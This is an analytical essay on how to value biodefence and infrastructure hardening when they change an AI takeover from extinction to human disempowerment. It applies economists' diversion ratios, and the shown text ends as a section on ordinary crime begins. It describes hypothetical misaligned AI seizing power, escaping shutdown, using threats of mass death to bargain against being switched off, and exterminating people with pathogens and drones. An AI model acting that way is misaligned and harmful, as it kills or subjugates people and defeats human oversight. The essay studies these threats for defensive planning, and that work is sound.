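# What defensive spending is worth when it changes how an AI catastrophe happens, not whether it happens

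## What does it mean for a defence to change the mode of a catastrophe?

Research on catastrophic AI risk deals mostly with how to keep AI systems from acting against the people who build them. A smaller body of work covers defences that would keep people alive if that failed, such as respirators, clean indoor air, early warning of new diseases, and power and water systems that keep working under attack. Governments and philanthropists already pay for such defences, usually to protect against epidemics, terrorists or hostile states. Against a powerful AI system, however, a defence might stop it from killing everyone and still leave it in charge of the world. The value of such a defence depends on how one compares human extinction with survival under AI rule.

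An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its designers did not intend. A *takeover* happens when misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the human world, against the wishes of the people who built them. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, such as money or control of energy and computing technology. Bales also requires that the AI systems actively seize this power. This excludes a general who makes himself dictator with obedient AI weapons, even though he would disempower nearly everyone. It also excludes the slow growth of a world too complicated for people to steer.

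*Extermination* is a takeover in which the AI systems kill every human, and *extinction* is the state that results. A well-known example comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scene, which Vitalik Buterin analyses in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), an AI system named Consensus-1 controls the world and spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it finds the remaining people too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits while they silently infect almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Consensus-1 has power before the killing starts, so a defence that defeated the weapons and the drones would not by itself have put people back in charge.

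*Disempowerment* is a takeover in which humans survive but no longer control their collective future. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a misaligned AI that conserves humans much as people conserve giant pandas. Bales distinguishes three losses that can be called disempowerment. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to find food and shelter, form friendships and build a decent life. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Of these, the definition used here requires only disenfranchisement. Humans might live well on less than one per cent of the world's income, or they might live in poverty and fear.

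*Permanent subjugation* is disempowerment that humans never reverse, whether they are treated cruelly or live in comfort. For example, a thousand years from now, a few million people might live in towns that AI systems supply and police. They elect mayors and argue about schools, but their elections don't affect what the AI systems do with the rest of the planet, and no revolt could succeed.

The three outcomes left to compare are human control, disempowerment and extinction. Human control covers every future without a takeover, even those with wars or dictators. A defence changes the *mode* of a catastrophe when it moves probability from extinction to disempowerment without changing the total probability of a takeover.

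### What the defences interrupt

*Biodefence* here means measures that keep people alive in a biological attack once the pathogen is loose. The term usually covers more. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, divides the work into prevention, detection, attribution, readiness, response and resilience, and includes controls on AI models and DNA synthesis under prevention. *The Four Pillars*, a biodefence plan from 2025, starts from two constraints on any pathogen: it has to enter a body to do harm, and it has to spread widely to cause a catastrophe, which makes it detectable. Respirators block entry through the lungs, the hardest route to protect. Air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light clean the air in rooms where people take their respirators off. Routine genetic sequencing of samples looks for any unfamiliar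 organism, so that a slow-acting disease cannot infect most of the world unnoticed. Vaccines and drugs come last, after scientists have identified the threat. RAND, an American policy research institute, matches the physical measures to three kinds of attack: respirators and air decontamination for a pathogen that spreads fast, detection for one that spreads before symptoms appear, and safe zones with protective equipment for one that persists in the environment. Buterin's rough guess is that better air, prompt warning to the infected and somewhat stronger immune defences could together cut the number of people each patient infects by a factor of 10 to 20.

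*Infrastructure hardening* means measures that keep power, water, food and communications working under attack. Examples include code checked by mathematical proof, chips whose contents a buyer can verify, control systems with no connection to the internet, and rules that require several employees to act together to override a plant's safety controls. These measures help stop an attacker who has broken into a system from using it to do physical damage. They also limit the deaths that follow a first strike, when people lose running water and hospitals lose power. Biodefence overlaps with hardening because masked workers can keep the plants running; *The Four Pillars* cites estimates that the United States would need to protect between 12 and 45 million people to prevent its infrastructure from collapsing. How well hardening would hold against a very capable AI is disputed. A RAND paper is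 hopeful about such safeguards, but a commentary on it, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, objects that human attackers have already beaten several of them, and that an attacker can use infrastructure as a weapon as well as switch it off. Control of infrastructure is also part of what an AI system would need in order to rule, so hardening bears on the takeover itself more directly than masks do.

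### One stockpile, four effects

Suppose that Norway has bought a respirator for every resident. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose biosecurity team at the funder Open Philanthropy devised the four-pillar plan, gave this example in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and put the cost at $50 million. He has in mind reusable rubber masks that stop about 99 per cent of incoming particles, run for six months on one set of filters and keep for 20 years in storage.

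The masks' long shelf life helps answer one objection. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a reply to Buterin on LessWrong, points out that in such a scenario AI systems would produce the defensive technology, and could fail to deliver it or deliver poor versions. This is less of a risk for masks already stored in a Norwegian warehouse before the scenario begins than for devices that have not yet been invented.

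Now an AI system prepares to release a lethal airborne pathogen.

The masks might prevent the takeover if the plan depends on the staff of power stations, data centres and army bases being dead or too frightened to act. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, notes that a credible threat to kill everyone would put a rogue system in a very strong position to bargain its way out of a shutdown. People with masks could refuse the bargain, keep working and switch the system off. The system might also foresee this and never attempt a takeover. Snyder-Beattie calls this deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it look unlikely to succeed. This would be hard for one small country to achieve, but easier if most rich countries held similar stocks.

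The masks might instead change the mode, if the system already controls the factories, weapons and communications, as Consensus-1 does, and is using the pathogen only to get rid of people. Several million Norwegians would then survive the release. Hunting them down would take resources and carry some risk, so the system might leave them alive under its rule, or not release the pathogen at all and leave everyone alive. Buterin describes a similar case, arguing that a high probability of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking at all. That would be a success for the defence, but the AI would keep its position.

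It is hard to say how often this would happen, because the defences only work under certain conditions. Buterin lists three: local authorities that the AI does not control run physical security, the AI cannot hack every country's defences at once, and it does not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. The takeover may well fail if all three hold firmly, but if all three have collapsed, the AI can have the masks collected and burnt. The mode changes only between these extremes, when the AI is strong enough to rule but killing the last few million people is more trouble than it is worth.

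In other attacks, the masks would save lives without deciding whether humanity survives. The commentary on hardening describes an AI that kills 1 per cent of the world's population to show its power and scares the rest into submission. One per cent of Norwegians is about 55,000 people, and the masks might save most of them, but humanity would survive and lose control with or without the masks. The masks also would not decide whether humanity survives a plague that would spare remote islands regardless of Norway's stockpile. Saving 55,000 people is an enormous good by any ordinary standard of public health, but it does not move the world from one of the three outcomes to another.

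Finally, the masks may only delay the catastrophe. Snyder-Beattie describes his whole plan as a way to buy time by keeping society running until vaccines and drugs arrive. Delay helps the defenders against a terrorist group that has already done all the harm it can, but an AI system can use those six months too. Snyder-Beattie himself raises the possibility that an AI could cripple humanity with biological weapons and then attack the survivors. If the Norwegians survive the spring but the system kills them in autumn, the masks have postponed extinction without changing the mode of the catastrophe. The extra months still matter to the people who live through them, and they may give someone a chance to stop the takeover.

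Laboratories can measure how well a mask filters air, but not which of these effects it would have, because that depends on how much power the AI holds when it attacks and what the attack is meant to achieve.

### Two counts that mislead

People who compare work on extreme risks often count the catastrophes it averts, or only the extinctions. Snyder-Beattie counts extinctions to argue that biosecurity can still compete for money and talent. He puts the chance that a biological catastrophe threatens human survival at 1 to 3 per cent and compares it with a 30 per cent chance of extinction from AI. This method is mostly sound for attacks by terrorists or states, because survivors will usually still govern themselves, but it goes wrong when the attacker could rule them.

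The other version counts existential catastrophes. Forethought and Bales both use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a desirable future. An *existential catastrophe* happens when such a risk is realised. Examples include human extinction, a world dictatorship that never ends, and the AI that keeps humans like pandas while it makes a future of almost no value. Permanent subjugation therefore normally counts as an existential catastrophe, unless the AI civilisation is so good that little of the potential is wasted.

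These invented numbers illustrate how the two counts differ. Without the masks, the chances are 90 per cent for human control, 4 per cent for disempowerment and 6 per cent for extinction, and any disempowerment is permanent.

| Effect of the masks | Human control | Disempowerment | Extinction | Extinction risk averted | Existential risk averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
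| Prevent a takeover | 92 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Change the mode | 90 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Reduce deaths only | 90 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay only | 90 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The mode change lowers the count of extinctions by the same two points as preventing a takeover would, even though the survivors lose their freedom. It doesn't lower the count of existential catastrophes, because that count ignores whether eight billion people live or die. Both counts also leave out the lives and months in the bottom two rows, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis can include. If people could sometimes regain control after a takeover, the mode change would lower the count of existential catastrophes too, but only because of those recoveries.

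Some of the main arguments about AI risk also define their terms in ways that hide a change of mode. One such argument defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. Extinction is then one form of disempowerment, since people who do not exist determine nothing. Bales likewise notes that extinction would plausibly bring disenfranchisement with it. This definition is reasonable for an argument about whether humanity will lose control. But the probability of disempowerment in this broad sense is the sum of the two middle columns of the table, so it does not change when a defence changes only the mode. It is 10 per cent in every row except the one where the masks prevent a takeover. Forethought's essay criticises an exclusive focus on existential risk, but its own accounting has a similar gap. Under that accounting, an action's value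 depends on how much it changes the probability of existential catastrophe and how much it improves the futures that escape one, whereas a mode change only replaces one existential catastrophe with another.

Real defences will rarely fit neatly into one row. If a stockpile lowers the risk of extinction, some of that probability will shift to continued human control and some to disempowerment. The value of the spending therefore depends on how readily an AI system that cannot exterminate humanity would disempower it instead, and on how bad permanent subjugation is compared with extinction.

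## How is a marginal dollar of such spending valued?

A marginal dollar is one dollar beyond what governments and philanthropists already spend on a defence. Its value is the probability of extinction it removes from the threat that defence targets, multiplied by the worth of each unit removed. Engineers and threat analysts have to estimate how much it removes. The worth of each unit depends on how much of that probability shifts to other ways a catastrophe could happen. Economists who study how shoppers switch between products have already worked out most of the arithmetic for this.

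Suppose that a defence lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. A share d of that point, the *diversion ratio*, reappears as disempowerment, and the rest, 1 − d, goes to human control. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a good future under human control is worth 1, permanent subjugation has the *relative value* v, which can be negative. For the moment, count every future under human control as a good one and every disempowerment as permanent. The value gained per unit of extinction probability removed is then

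G = d·v + (1 − d) = 1 − d(1 − v).

The term d·v is the gain from people who stay alive under AI rule. The term 1 − d is the gain from preventing takeover, which is worth the full 1. The formula subtracts nothing for the extinction that the defence removes, because extinction is worth 0. The right-hand form starts from 1, the value of replacing extinction with a good future, and subtracts the shortfall 1 − v for the share d that ends in subjugation. With d = 0.8 and v = 0.01, G is 0.008 + 0.2 = 0.208. Almost all of this comes from the fifth of the probability that shifts to human control.

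Some futures under human control would be bad. If the average future under human control is worth c, the term 1 − d becomes c(1 − d), and with c = 0.7 the same example gives 0.148. People might also regain control after a takeover, which would bring the value of disempowerment closer to that of human control, or the AI might kill them later, which would bring it closer to 0.

G can be converted into money using the value that governments put on a life. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income per head in the United States. Jones bases this on the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value an existing life. Gilson (2026), summarising the work, describes two worst cases: an engineered supervirus in the wrong hands, and an AI that wipes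 people out much as an alien species might. Neither leaves anyone alive under AI rule, so the $100,000 corresponds to d = 0. If some of the probability goes to disempowerment instead, the figure must be multiplied by G. It falls to $20,800 per person at d = 0.8 and v = 0.01, and becomes a loss of $60,000 at the same d and v = −1. Here v is the value that people alive today would put on their own remaining years under AI rule. Anyone who also counts future generations needs a larger sum and perhaps a different v.

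In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on AI risk can be justified without giving any weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue more generally that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on catastrophic risk than governments now do. Because so much is at stake, a cheap defence can be worth buying even when G is small, though it fails the cost-benefit test at any price when G is negative.

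### The break-even point

A pure mode change has d = 1, which makes G equal to v. All the value of the spending then lies in the difference between subjugation and extinction. For other diversion ratios, setting G to zero gives the break-even point:

d = 1/(1 − v).

At v = −1 the break-even share is 0.5, so the spending does harm if more than half of the removed probability turns into disempowerment. At v = −0.25 the break-even share is 0.8. It reaches 1 when disempowerment is as bad as extinction (v = 0) and is above 1 for every positive v. Someone who thinks disempowerment is even slightly better than extinction may therefore find a mode change nearly worthless, but not harmful.

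The table gives G for three values of v and three diversion ratios. The numbers are illustrative.

| Diversion ratio d | v = 0.9 | v = 0.01 | v = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.984 | 0.842 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.208 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | −1 |

If life under AI rule is nearly as good as freedom (v = 0.9), the diversion ratio hardly matters, because a defence that keeps people alive preserves most of the value whoever ends up in charge. If subjugation loses almost everything of value (v = 0.01), G falls by three quarters between d = 0.16 and d = 0.8, and by a further factor of 20 between d = 0.8 and d = 1. Rounding a diversion ratio of 0.95 up to 1 would then be a serious mistake, since it would reduce G from about 0.06 to 0.01. At v = −1, the spending goes from clearly good to clearly bad within the table's range of diversion ratios.

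### What economists mean by diversion

Competition authorities use diversion ratios to judge mergers. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) defines the ratio as the fraction of consumers leaving a product after a price rise who switch to a particular substitute. Using a common set of car-market data, the paper finds that about 3.2 per cent of buyers who leave the Honda Accord after a small price rise switch to the Toyota Camry, and under 1 per cent to a Cadillac. If Honda and Toyota merged, the joint firm would keep the customers who switched to the Camry, so it would have more reason to raise the Accord's price. Some of the buyers who leave the Accord buy no car at all, which economists call choosing the outside good.

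A defence against extermination works like a price rise. It makes killing everyone take longer, use more resources or be less certain to succeed. In this analogy, disempowerment is the close substitute and human control is the outside good.

*The Diversion Story* (ten Kate and Niels, 2014) points out that economists have used "diversion ratio" in two ways. It can mean the fraction of customers leaving product A who switch to product B, or the extra sales of B divided by the lost sales of A. The fraction must lie between 0 and 1, but the sales ratio need not, because a change in A can also affect people who never bought it. *Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026) uses the sales ratio, defined for a very small price rise as the rate of change of B's sales divided by that of A's, with the sign reversed. The diversion ratio d is also a ratio of this kind: the rise in the probability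 of disempowerment divided by the fall in the probability of extinction.

*Nonparametric mixed logit model with market-level parameters estimated from market share data* (2023) explains that a negative ratio between two ways of travelling means they are complements, so when one becomes less attractive, people use the other less too. A defence against extermination would have a similar effect if it also deterred disempowerment, as Norway's masks might. If each point of extinction risk it removed also removed a fifth of a point of disempowerment risk, d would be −0.2. G would then be 1.198 at v = 0.01 and 1.4 at v = −1, because the extra deterrence is worth more when disempowerment is worse.

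A ratio above 1 means that the defence raises the total risk of takeover. An AI that cannot yet run the economy with robots needs working power stations and people to staff them. Hardened infrastructure and a protected workforce might allow a takeover that would otherwise have wrecked the AI's own supplies. Officials who trusted the masks might also become careless about controlling AI systems. With d = 1.2 and v = 0.01, G is −0.188, so the spending does harm even though subjugation is slightly better than extinction. At v = 0.9, G is 0.88 for the same defence.

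### Deriving the ratio from the AI's choice

Nobody can survey misaligned AI systems about their second choices, but a model of choice can at least show which assumptions lead to a high or low d.

This example uses invented probabilities of 0.80 for human control, 0.15 for disempowerment and 0.05 for extinction. In the logit, the standard economic model of choice, an option's probability is its attractiveness divided by the total attractiveness of all the options. For an AI system, attractiveness would depend on how well an outcome serves the system's goals, what it takes to bring about and how likely the attempt is to fail. The probabilities reflect a forecaster's ignorance of these factors, not random choice by the AI.

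Now let a defence make extermination less attractive and leave the other two options as they were. The odds between disempowerment and human control stay at 15 to 80, so the lost probability spreads between them in that proportion:

d = 0.15/(1 − 0.05) = 0.15/0.95 ≈ 0.16.

Conlon and Mortimer derive the general formula for the ratio, which is the substitute's share divided by one minus the share held by the product that loses buyers. In this model the ratio is the same for a small change and for a complete ban. If a defence halved the risk of extinction from 5 to 2.5 per cent, the probability of human control would rise by about 2.1 percentage points and that of disempowerment by about 0.4, so on these assumptions biodefence mainly prevents takeovers.

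The assumption of proportional switching has a well-known problem. Suppose that half of a town's commuters drive, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue bus on the same route. If the council cancels the blue bus, nearly all of its passengers would switch to the red bus, but the logit model predicts that two thirds would drive and only one third would take the red bus. TFResource's *Chapter 8 Nested Logit Model* traces the error to the model's requirement that the ratio of any two options' shares stay the same whatever happens to the other options.

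In the car data this error is large. Under the plain logit, about 89 per cent of the buyers who leave a typical car model would buy no car at all. Conlon and Mortimer estimate about 20 per cent, using a fuller statistical model that lets tastes differ. The plain logit gives the higher figure because most households buy no new car in a given year, and it assigns most of the leavers to that large group, even though people who were about to buy one car are much more likely than average to buy another. In the AI example the large group is human control, at 80 per cent. The same mistake there would make a defence look far better at prevention than it is, because an AI that was about to exterminate humanity is probably much more likely than average to be able and willing to rule it.

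Extermination and disempowerment also require many of the same steps. In both cases, an AI has to escape shutdown, get hold of computers and factories, and defeat or deceive the people who would resist. If it can do this well enough to kill everyone, it may be able to do it well enough to govern them. The *nested logit* model accounts for such overlap by grouping similar options into nests. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2021) shows that the model amounts to relaxing the fixed-ratio property for options that a person's choices reveal to be similar. Here the two kinds of takeover form one nest, and human control has its own.

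The *nest correlation*, ρ, measures the strength of the likeness on a scale from 0 to 1. *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* describes it as the correlation between the unobserved parts of the options' attractiveness. At 0, the model is the plain logit. At 0.8, a hidden fact that makes an AI likely to choose one kind of takeover, such as a strong dislike of being switched off, will usually make it likely to choose the other.

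Write p for the total probability of takeover, here 0.20, and s for the share of takeovers that end in extermination, here 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. The formula that Conlon and Mortimer derive for two products in the same nest then becomes

d = (1 − s)·Z/(1 − s·Z), where Z = ρ + (1 − ρ)·p.

With ρ = 0.8, Z is 0.84 and the diversion ratio d is 0.63/0.79, or about 0.80. That is a fivefold rise from the same starting probabilities, and it comes entirely from assuming that the two kinds of takeover are more alike. As ρ approaches 1, they become perfect substitutes, and Z and d both approach 1. Even well-estimated probabilities are therefore not enough to determine what a defence is worth.

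At v = 0.01 the rise in d cuts G from 0.84 to 0.21. The defence does not necessarily lose three quarters of its value, because G is the value per unit of extinction removed, and the number of units removed changes too. When disempowerment is a close substitute for extermination, an AI gives up extermination more readily, so the same worsening of extermination's prospects removes more of it.

The next table shows what the nested formulas give for a defence that makes extermination 1 per cent less attractive. Probabilities are in chances per million, and the last three columns give the total value in the same units.

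| ρ | Extinction removed | To disempowerment | To human control | Value at v = 0.9 | Value at v = 0.01 | Value at v = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 475 | 75 | 400 | 468 | 401 | 325 |
| 0.5 | 850 | 450 | 400 | 805 | 405 | −50 |
| 0.8 | 1,975 | 1,575 | 400 | 1,818 | 416 | −1,175 |

The probability of human control rises by 400 in a million in every row. At a higher correlation the defence removes more extinction risk, but for a small change all of the extra risk removed turns into disempowerment. The amount prevented therefore stays the same, while its share of the removed extinction risk falls from 84 per cent to 20. For someone who puts v at 0.01, the extra disempowerment is worth almost nothing, so the value of the defence hardly changes. At v = 0.9 the value almost quadruples, and at v = −1 a gain turns into a heavy loss.

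The result is different for a large programme, such as a defence that made extermination impossible. Under the plain logit, 4.2 of the 5 percentage points would go to human control. With ρ = 0.8, only 0.9 would go to human control and 4.1 would go to disempowerment. Close substitution here reduces the amount of prevention as well as the share, because an AI that can easily switch to ruling people loses little when it can't kill them all. At v = 0.01, moving from the plain logit to ρ = 0.8 would reduce the programme's value by more than three quarters. A funder deciding on one more shipment of masks and a government deciding whether to protect its entire population could therefore reasonably use different estimates.

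Different defences will also have different diversion ratios. Conlon and Mortimer show that a measured ratio is an average over the buyers who respond to a particular change. A price rise moves people who care about price, while closing a shop moves everyone who used it. Similarly, masks might mainly affect an AI that already holds power and wants to get rid of the survivors, and that AI can keep ruling if it fails. A hardened power grid might mainly affect an AI that needs a blackout to seize power. If the AI already rules in 80 of every 100 extinctions that masks avert, and fails to seize power in the other 20, d for masks is 0.8. The figure for the grid could be much lower.

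### When the total risk of takeover is fixed

When an AI already holds power, as Consensus-1 does, protecting people from its pathogens cannot change the total probability of takeover, so d is 1 and G is v. We still need to work out how much probability a dollar moves.

The odds of disempowerment against extermination are (1 − s)/s. The *substitution elasticity*, σ, is the percentage change in these odds when the relative attractiveness of the two changes by 1 per cent. If a dollar makes extermination less attractive by a proportion h, the odds rise by a proportion σ·h. A small proportional change in the odds changes the share s by s(1 − s) times as much, so extermination's share of takeovers falls by σ·s(1 − s)·h. Multiplying by p turns this share into a probability, and multiplying by v turns the probability into value:

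marginal value = p·σ·s(1 − s)·h·v.

Suppose p = 0.2, s = 0.25, σ = 2 and h = 0.1. The "dollar" must then stand for a large unit of spending, because no single dollar could make extermination a tenth less attractive. This unit moves a probability of 0.2 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.0075 from extinction to disempowerment, so extinction falls from 5 per cent to 4.25 per cent and disempowerment rises from 15 per cent to 15.75 per cent. The change is worth 0.0075v, which is 0.00675 at v = 0.9, 0.000075 at v = 0.01 and −0.0075 at v = −1.

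The factor s(1 − s) is largest when the AI is equally likely to choose either kind of takeover. If 95 per cent of takeovers would end in extermination, the factor drops from 0.1875 to 0.0475, and the same spending shifts about a quarter as much probability away from extermination, because a slight change in incentives is unlikely to dissuade an AI so strongly inclined to kill everyone. The factor is equally small at 5 per cent, where there is little risk of extermination left to remove.

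The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly the AI responds to a change in relative attractiveness, while the diversion ratio measures where the lost probability goes. *Merger Analysis with Unobserved Prices* (2024) derives a revenue diversion ratio for another standard economic model, in which the elasticity of substitution is constant. For a single representative consumer, that ratio depends only on market shares, not on the elasticity. In the nested logit, the two are linked through the correlation ρ, because the elasticity σ between options in a nest equals 1/(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to σ = 2, and 0.8 corresponds to σ = 5.

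This link makes it possible to combine the two kinds of effect. When a defence can lower the total risk of takeover as well as change its mode, the nested model gives a marginal value of

p(1 − p)·s·h·[1 − (1 − s)·v] + p·σ·s(1 − s)·h·v.

The term before the plus sign is the value of prevention. The takeover probability falls by p(1 − p)·s·h, and each takeover avoided replaces the average result of a takeover, (1 − s)·v, with a good future worth 1. The term after the plus sign is the value of the mode change, which is the same as in the case with a fixed total, and only this term contains the elasticity. With the same numbers as before, prevention contributes about 0.0040 and the mode change 0.0001 at v = 0.01. At v = 0.9 the mode change contributes more, about 0.0068 compared with 0.0013 for prevention. At v = −1 prevention contributes 0.0070 and the mode change −0.0075, so the two nearly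 cancel.

A higher elasticity therefore makes prevention a smaller share of what the defence achieves, and in a large programme it also reduces the amount of prevention. But it lets each dollar move more probability out of extinction. When the total is fixed, doubling σ from 2 to 4 doubles the probability moved, from 0.0075 to 0.015, which doubles the gain if v is positive and the loss if v is negative. Someone unsure whether subjugation is better or worse than extinction therefore has more to lose from a mistake when the AI switches easily.

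The model inaccurately treats an AI system as choosing among options the way a shopper does. For instance, its probability of human control combines systems that never attempt a takeover with systems that try and fail, and a defence could affect these quite differently. Several AI systems might also compete or bargain with one another. The figures of 0.16 and 0.80 depend on these simplifications, but the results about break-even points do not, since they follow from the definitions of d and v alone. Better estimates of the two figures would have to draw on how adversaries behave when someone blocks one of their options, and on what an AI would want with living people.

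### Other catastrophes in the background

The value of averting one catastrophe also depends on the others that society faces. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) gives a simple example in which a catastrophe will certainly halve consumption at a future date. Society would give up 33 per cent of its consumption, now and at that date, to avert it. If a second, identical catastrophe is also coming, society would give up 40 per cent to avert the first. The background danger raises the value of protection because each further loss hurts people more when they are going to be poor anyway.

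Averting both, however, is worth 60 per cent of consumption, not 80. Suppose that each costs 35 per cent to avert. Either project looks worthwhile by itself, because it is worth 40 per cent, yet society does best by buying only one. Once it has paid for one, averting the other is worth only 33 per cent of what is left, which is less than its cost. Martin and Pindyck's general rule is that, measured in utility, the benefits of averting several catastrophes add up but their costs multiply. The result requires people to be fairly averse to risk. If they are less averse, with what economists call log utility, each project can be judged separately.

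This effect is probably minor for biodefence. The $50 million that Snyder-Beattie suggests for Norway's masks is a tiny part of the country's income, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for small projects as long as there are not too many of them. But Martin and Pindyck calculate that a moderately risk-averse society facing many small catastrophes should avert only 17 of them, if averting each one is worth 2 per cent of consumption and costs 1.5 per cent.

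In their model, catastrophes also strike independently of one another. They extend the model to a policy that reduces two risks together, such as nuclear and biological terrorism, but not to a policy that replaces one catastrophe with another. That second extension is easy, because the benefit of reducing a risk is proportional to the reduction. If every extinction that a policy averts adds d subjugations, the net benefit per averted extinction is the loss from an extinction minus d times the loss from a subjugation. Measured against a good future, those losses are 1 and 1 − v, so the net benefit is 1 − d(1 − v), which is G again.

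Masks also protect against natural epidemics, a benefit that G leaves out. Using rough numbers that they describe as speculative, Martin and Pindyck estimate that averting a "mega-virus" would be worth about 16 per cent of consumption and would cost 2 per cent. *Welfare costs of catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2020), a later paper that adds deaths to the model, again finds that society should be willing to pay a large amount to avoid major pandemics. Someone who thinks that masks do harm in an AI takeover might still want to buy them if their benefit in natural epidemics outweighs that harm.

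In the model with two halvings of consumption, a second danger makes protection against the first more valuable, but the danger of AI takeover can make protection against extinction less valuable. Suppose the risk of extinction stays at 5 per cent but the risk of disempowerment is 45 per cent instead of 15. Even under the plain logit, d rises from 0.16 to 0.47, and at v = 0.01 G falls from 0.84 to 0.53, because more of the people whom the defence saves will live under AI rule. If work on controlling AI systems cut the risk of disempowerment to 2 per cent, G would rise to 0.98, and each unit of extinction risk that biodefence removes would be worth more.

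## What do human adversaries do when one method of attack is blocked?

Nobody has watched a misaligned AI respond to a defence, so the closest evidence on the diversion ratio d, the share of a blocked outcome that reappears as a different one, comes from hijackers, terrorists, ordinary criminals and the staff of state weapons programmes. Some gave up when a defence blocked them, and others seem to have replaced every blocked attack with another.

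### Metal detectors

Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers seized or tried to seize 124 American aircraft. From January 1973 the government required airlines to search every passenger and carry-on bag for weapons, and by the autumn of 1976 there had been only 11 more attempts. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, Landes tried to estimate how much of the fall was due to the searches. He fitted a statistical model to the years before 1973, explaining the number of hijackings in each quarter by the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of sentences, among other things. He then used the model to forecast the following years as if the searches had never begun and the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level of 81 per cent. He forecast 41 to 60 hijackings in addition to the 11 that occurred. The searches cost between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for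 each hijacking deterred, not counting the time passengers spent in queues.

Hijackings fell abroad too, so hijacking might have become less popular everywhere for reasons unrelated to American deterrence. Landes checked this by testing whether American deterrence could also "explain" foreign hijackings, which it should not if it had caused the American decline, and he found no significant effect. This is also some evidence against displacement to foreign airports, since that should have raised the foreign count as American enforcement got tougher, and there is no clear sign that it did. But Landes counted only hijackings, so we cannot tell from his figures whether anyone took up kidnapping instead.

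Many of the hijackers had no reason to switch to another method of attack. In 1969, 96 per cent of them wanted to reach Cuba, some for political reasons and some to escape prosecution at home. From late 1971 another 18 demanded a ransom and a parachute, and only one of them got away. Someone who hijacks a plane to reach Cuba gains nothing by kidnapping an ambassador, so for him d would be close to zero.

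Terrorists are more flexible. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They predicted each kind of attack from the recent history of all kinds, then tested whether the numbers shifted when a new policy began. After airports installed metal detectors, skyjackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, all rose. Incidents involving diplomats fell too, so they and skyjackings are complements, with a negative d. Fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations, as attackers waited for staff to come outside.

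The abstract of that paper gives directions of change without amounts. Bocchino, in *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an article from Enders's university, describes the substitution out of hijackings as one for one, which would mean a d of about 1. A later meta-analysis by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley allows a rough check. According to CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings at Airports (Counterterrorism Strategy)*, a summary on an American government site, they pooled five studies and found that airport security led to about 6.25 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. Dividing the second number by the first gives

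d ≈ 6.8/6.25 ≈ 1.09.

This figure is less reliable than five studies would suggest, because four of them used data from between 1968 and 1988 and so largely analysed the same events. Lum and colleagues found that airport security had no statistically significant effect on the total number of attacks, so the data do not show that the total rose. Kidnappings might also have become more common in the 1970s for other reasons. And Dugan, LaFree and Piquero report in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* that policy changes significantly reduced only non-terrorist hijackings. If they are right, the people who stopped hijacking planes may have been mostly different from those who started kidnapping diplomats, and 1.09 would overstate how much attackers switched methods.

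Counting attacks also leaves out how harmful each one is. Let h be the harm of a replacement attack divided by the harm of the one it replaces. The net benefit per blocked attack is then 1 − d·h, which is the formula for G from the previous section with h in place of 1 − v. With d at 1.09, airport screening keeps 78 per cent of its value if the replacement attacks are a fifth as harmful as hijackings. It does slightly more harm than good if they are equally harmful, and if they are twice as harmful, the net benefit is −1.18. According to an article from the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that terrorists who bypass buildings and attack people may cause fewer incidents but more suffering.

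Enders concluded that governments should go after terrorists' money, weapons and recruits, because this weakens every kind of attack, whereas guarding one kind of target encourages terrorists to switch to another. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, agree that governments rely too much on defences that deflect attacks, sometimes to less secure countries. But they also report that when governments restricted terrorist groups' finances after 2001, the groups quickly adapted by raising money from ransoms and moving it through informal transfer networks. Attackers can therefore adapt to losing resources too, though having to find new funds probably sets them back more than having to pick a new target.

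### Ordinary crime

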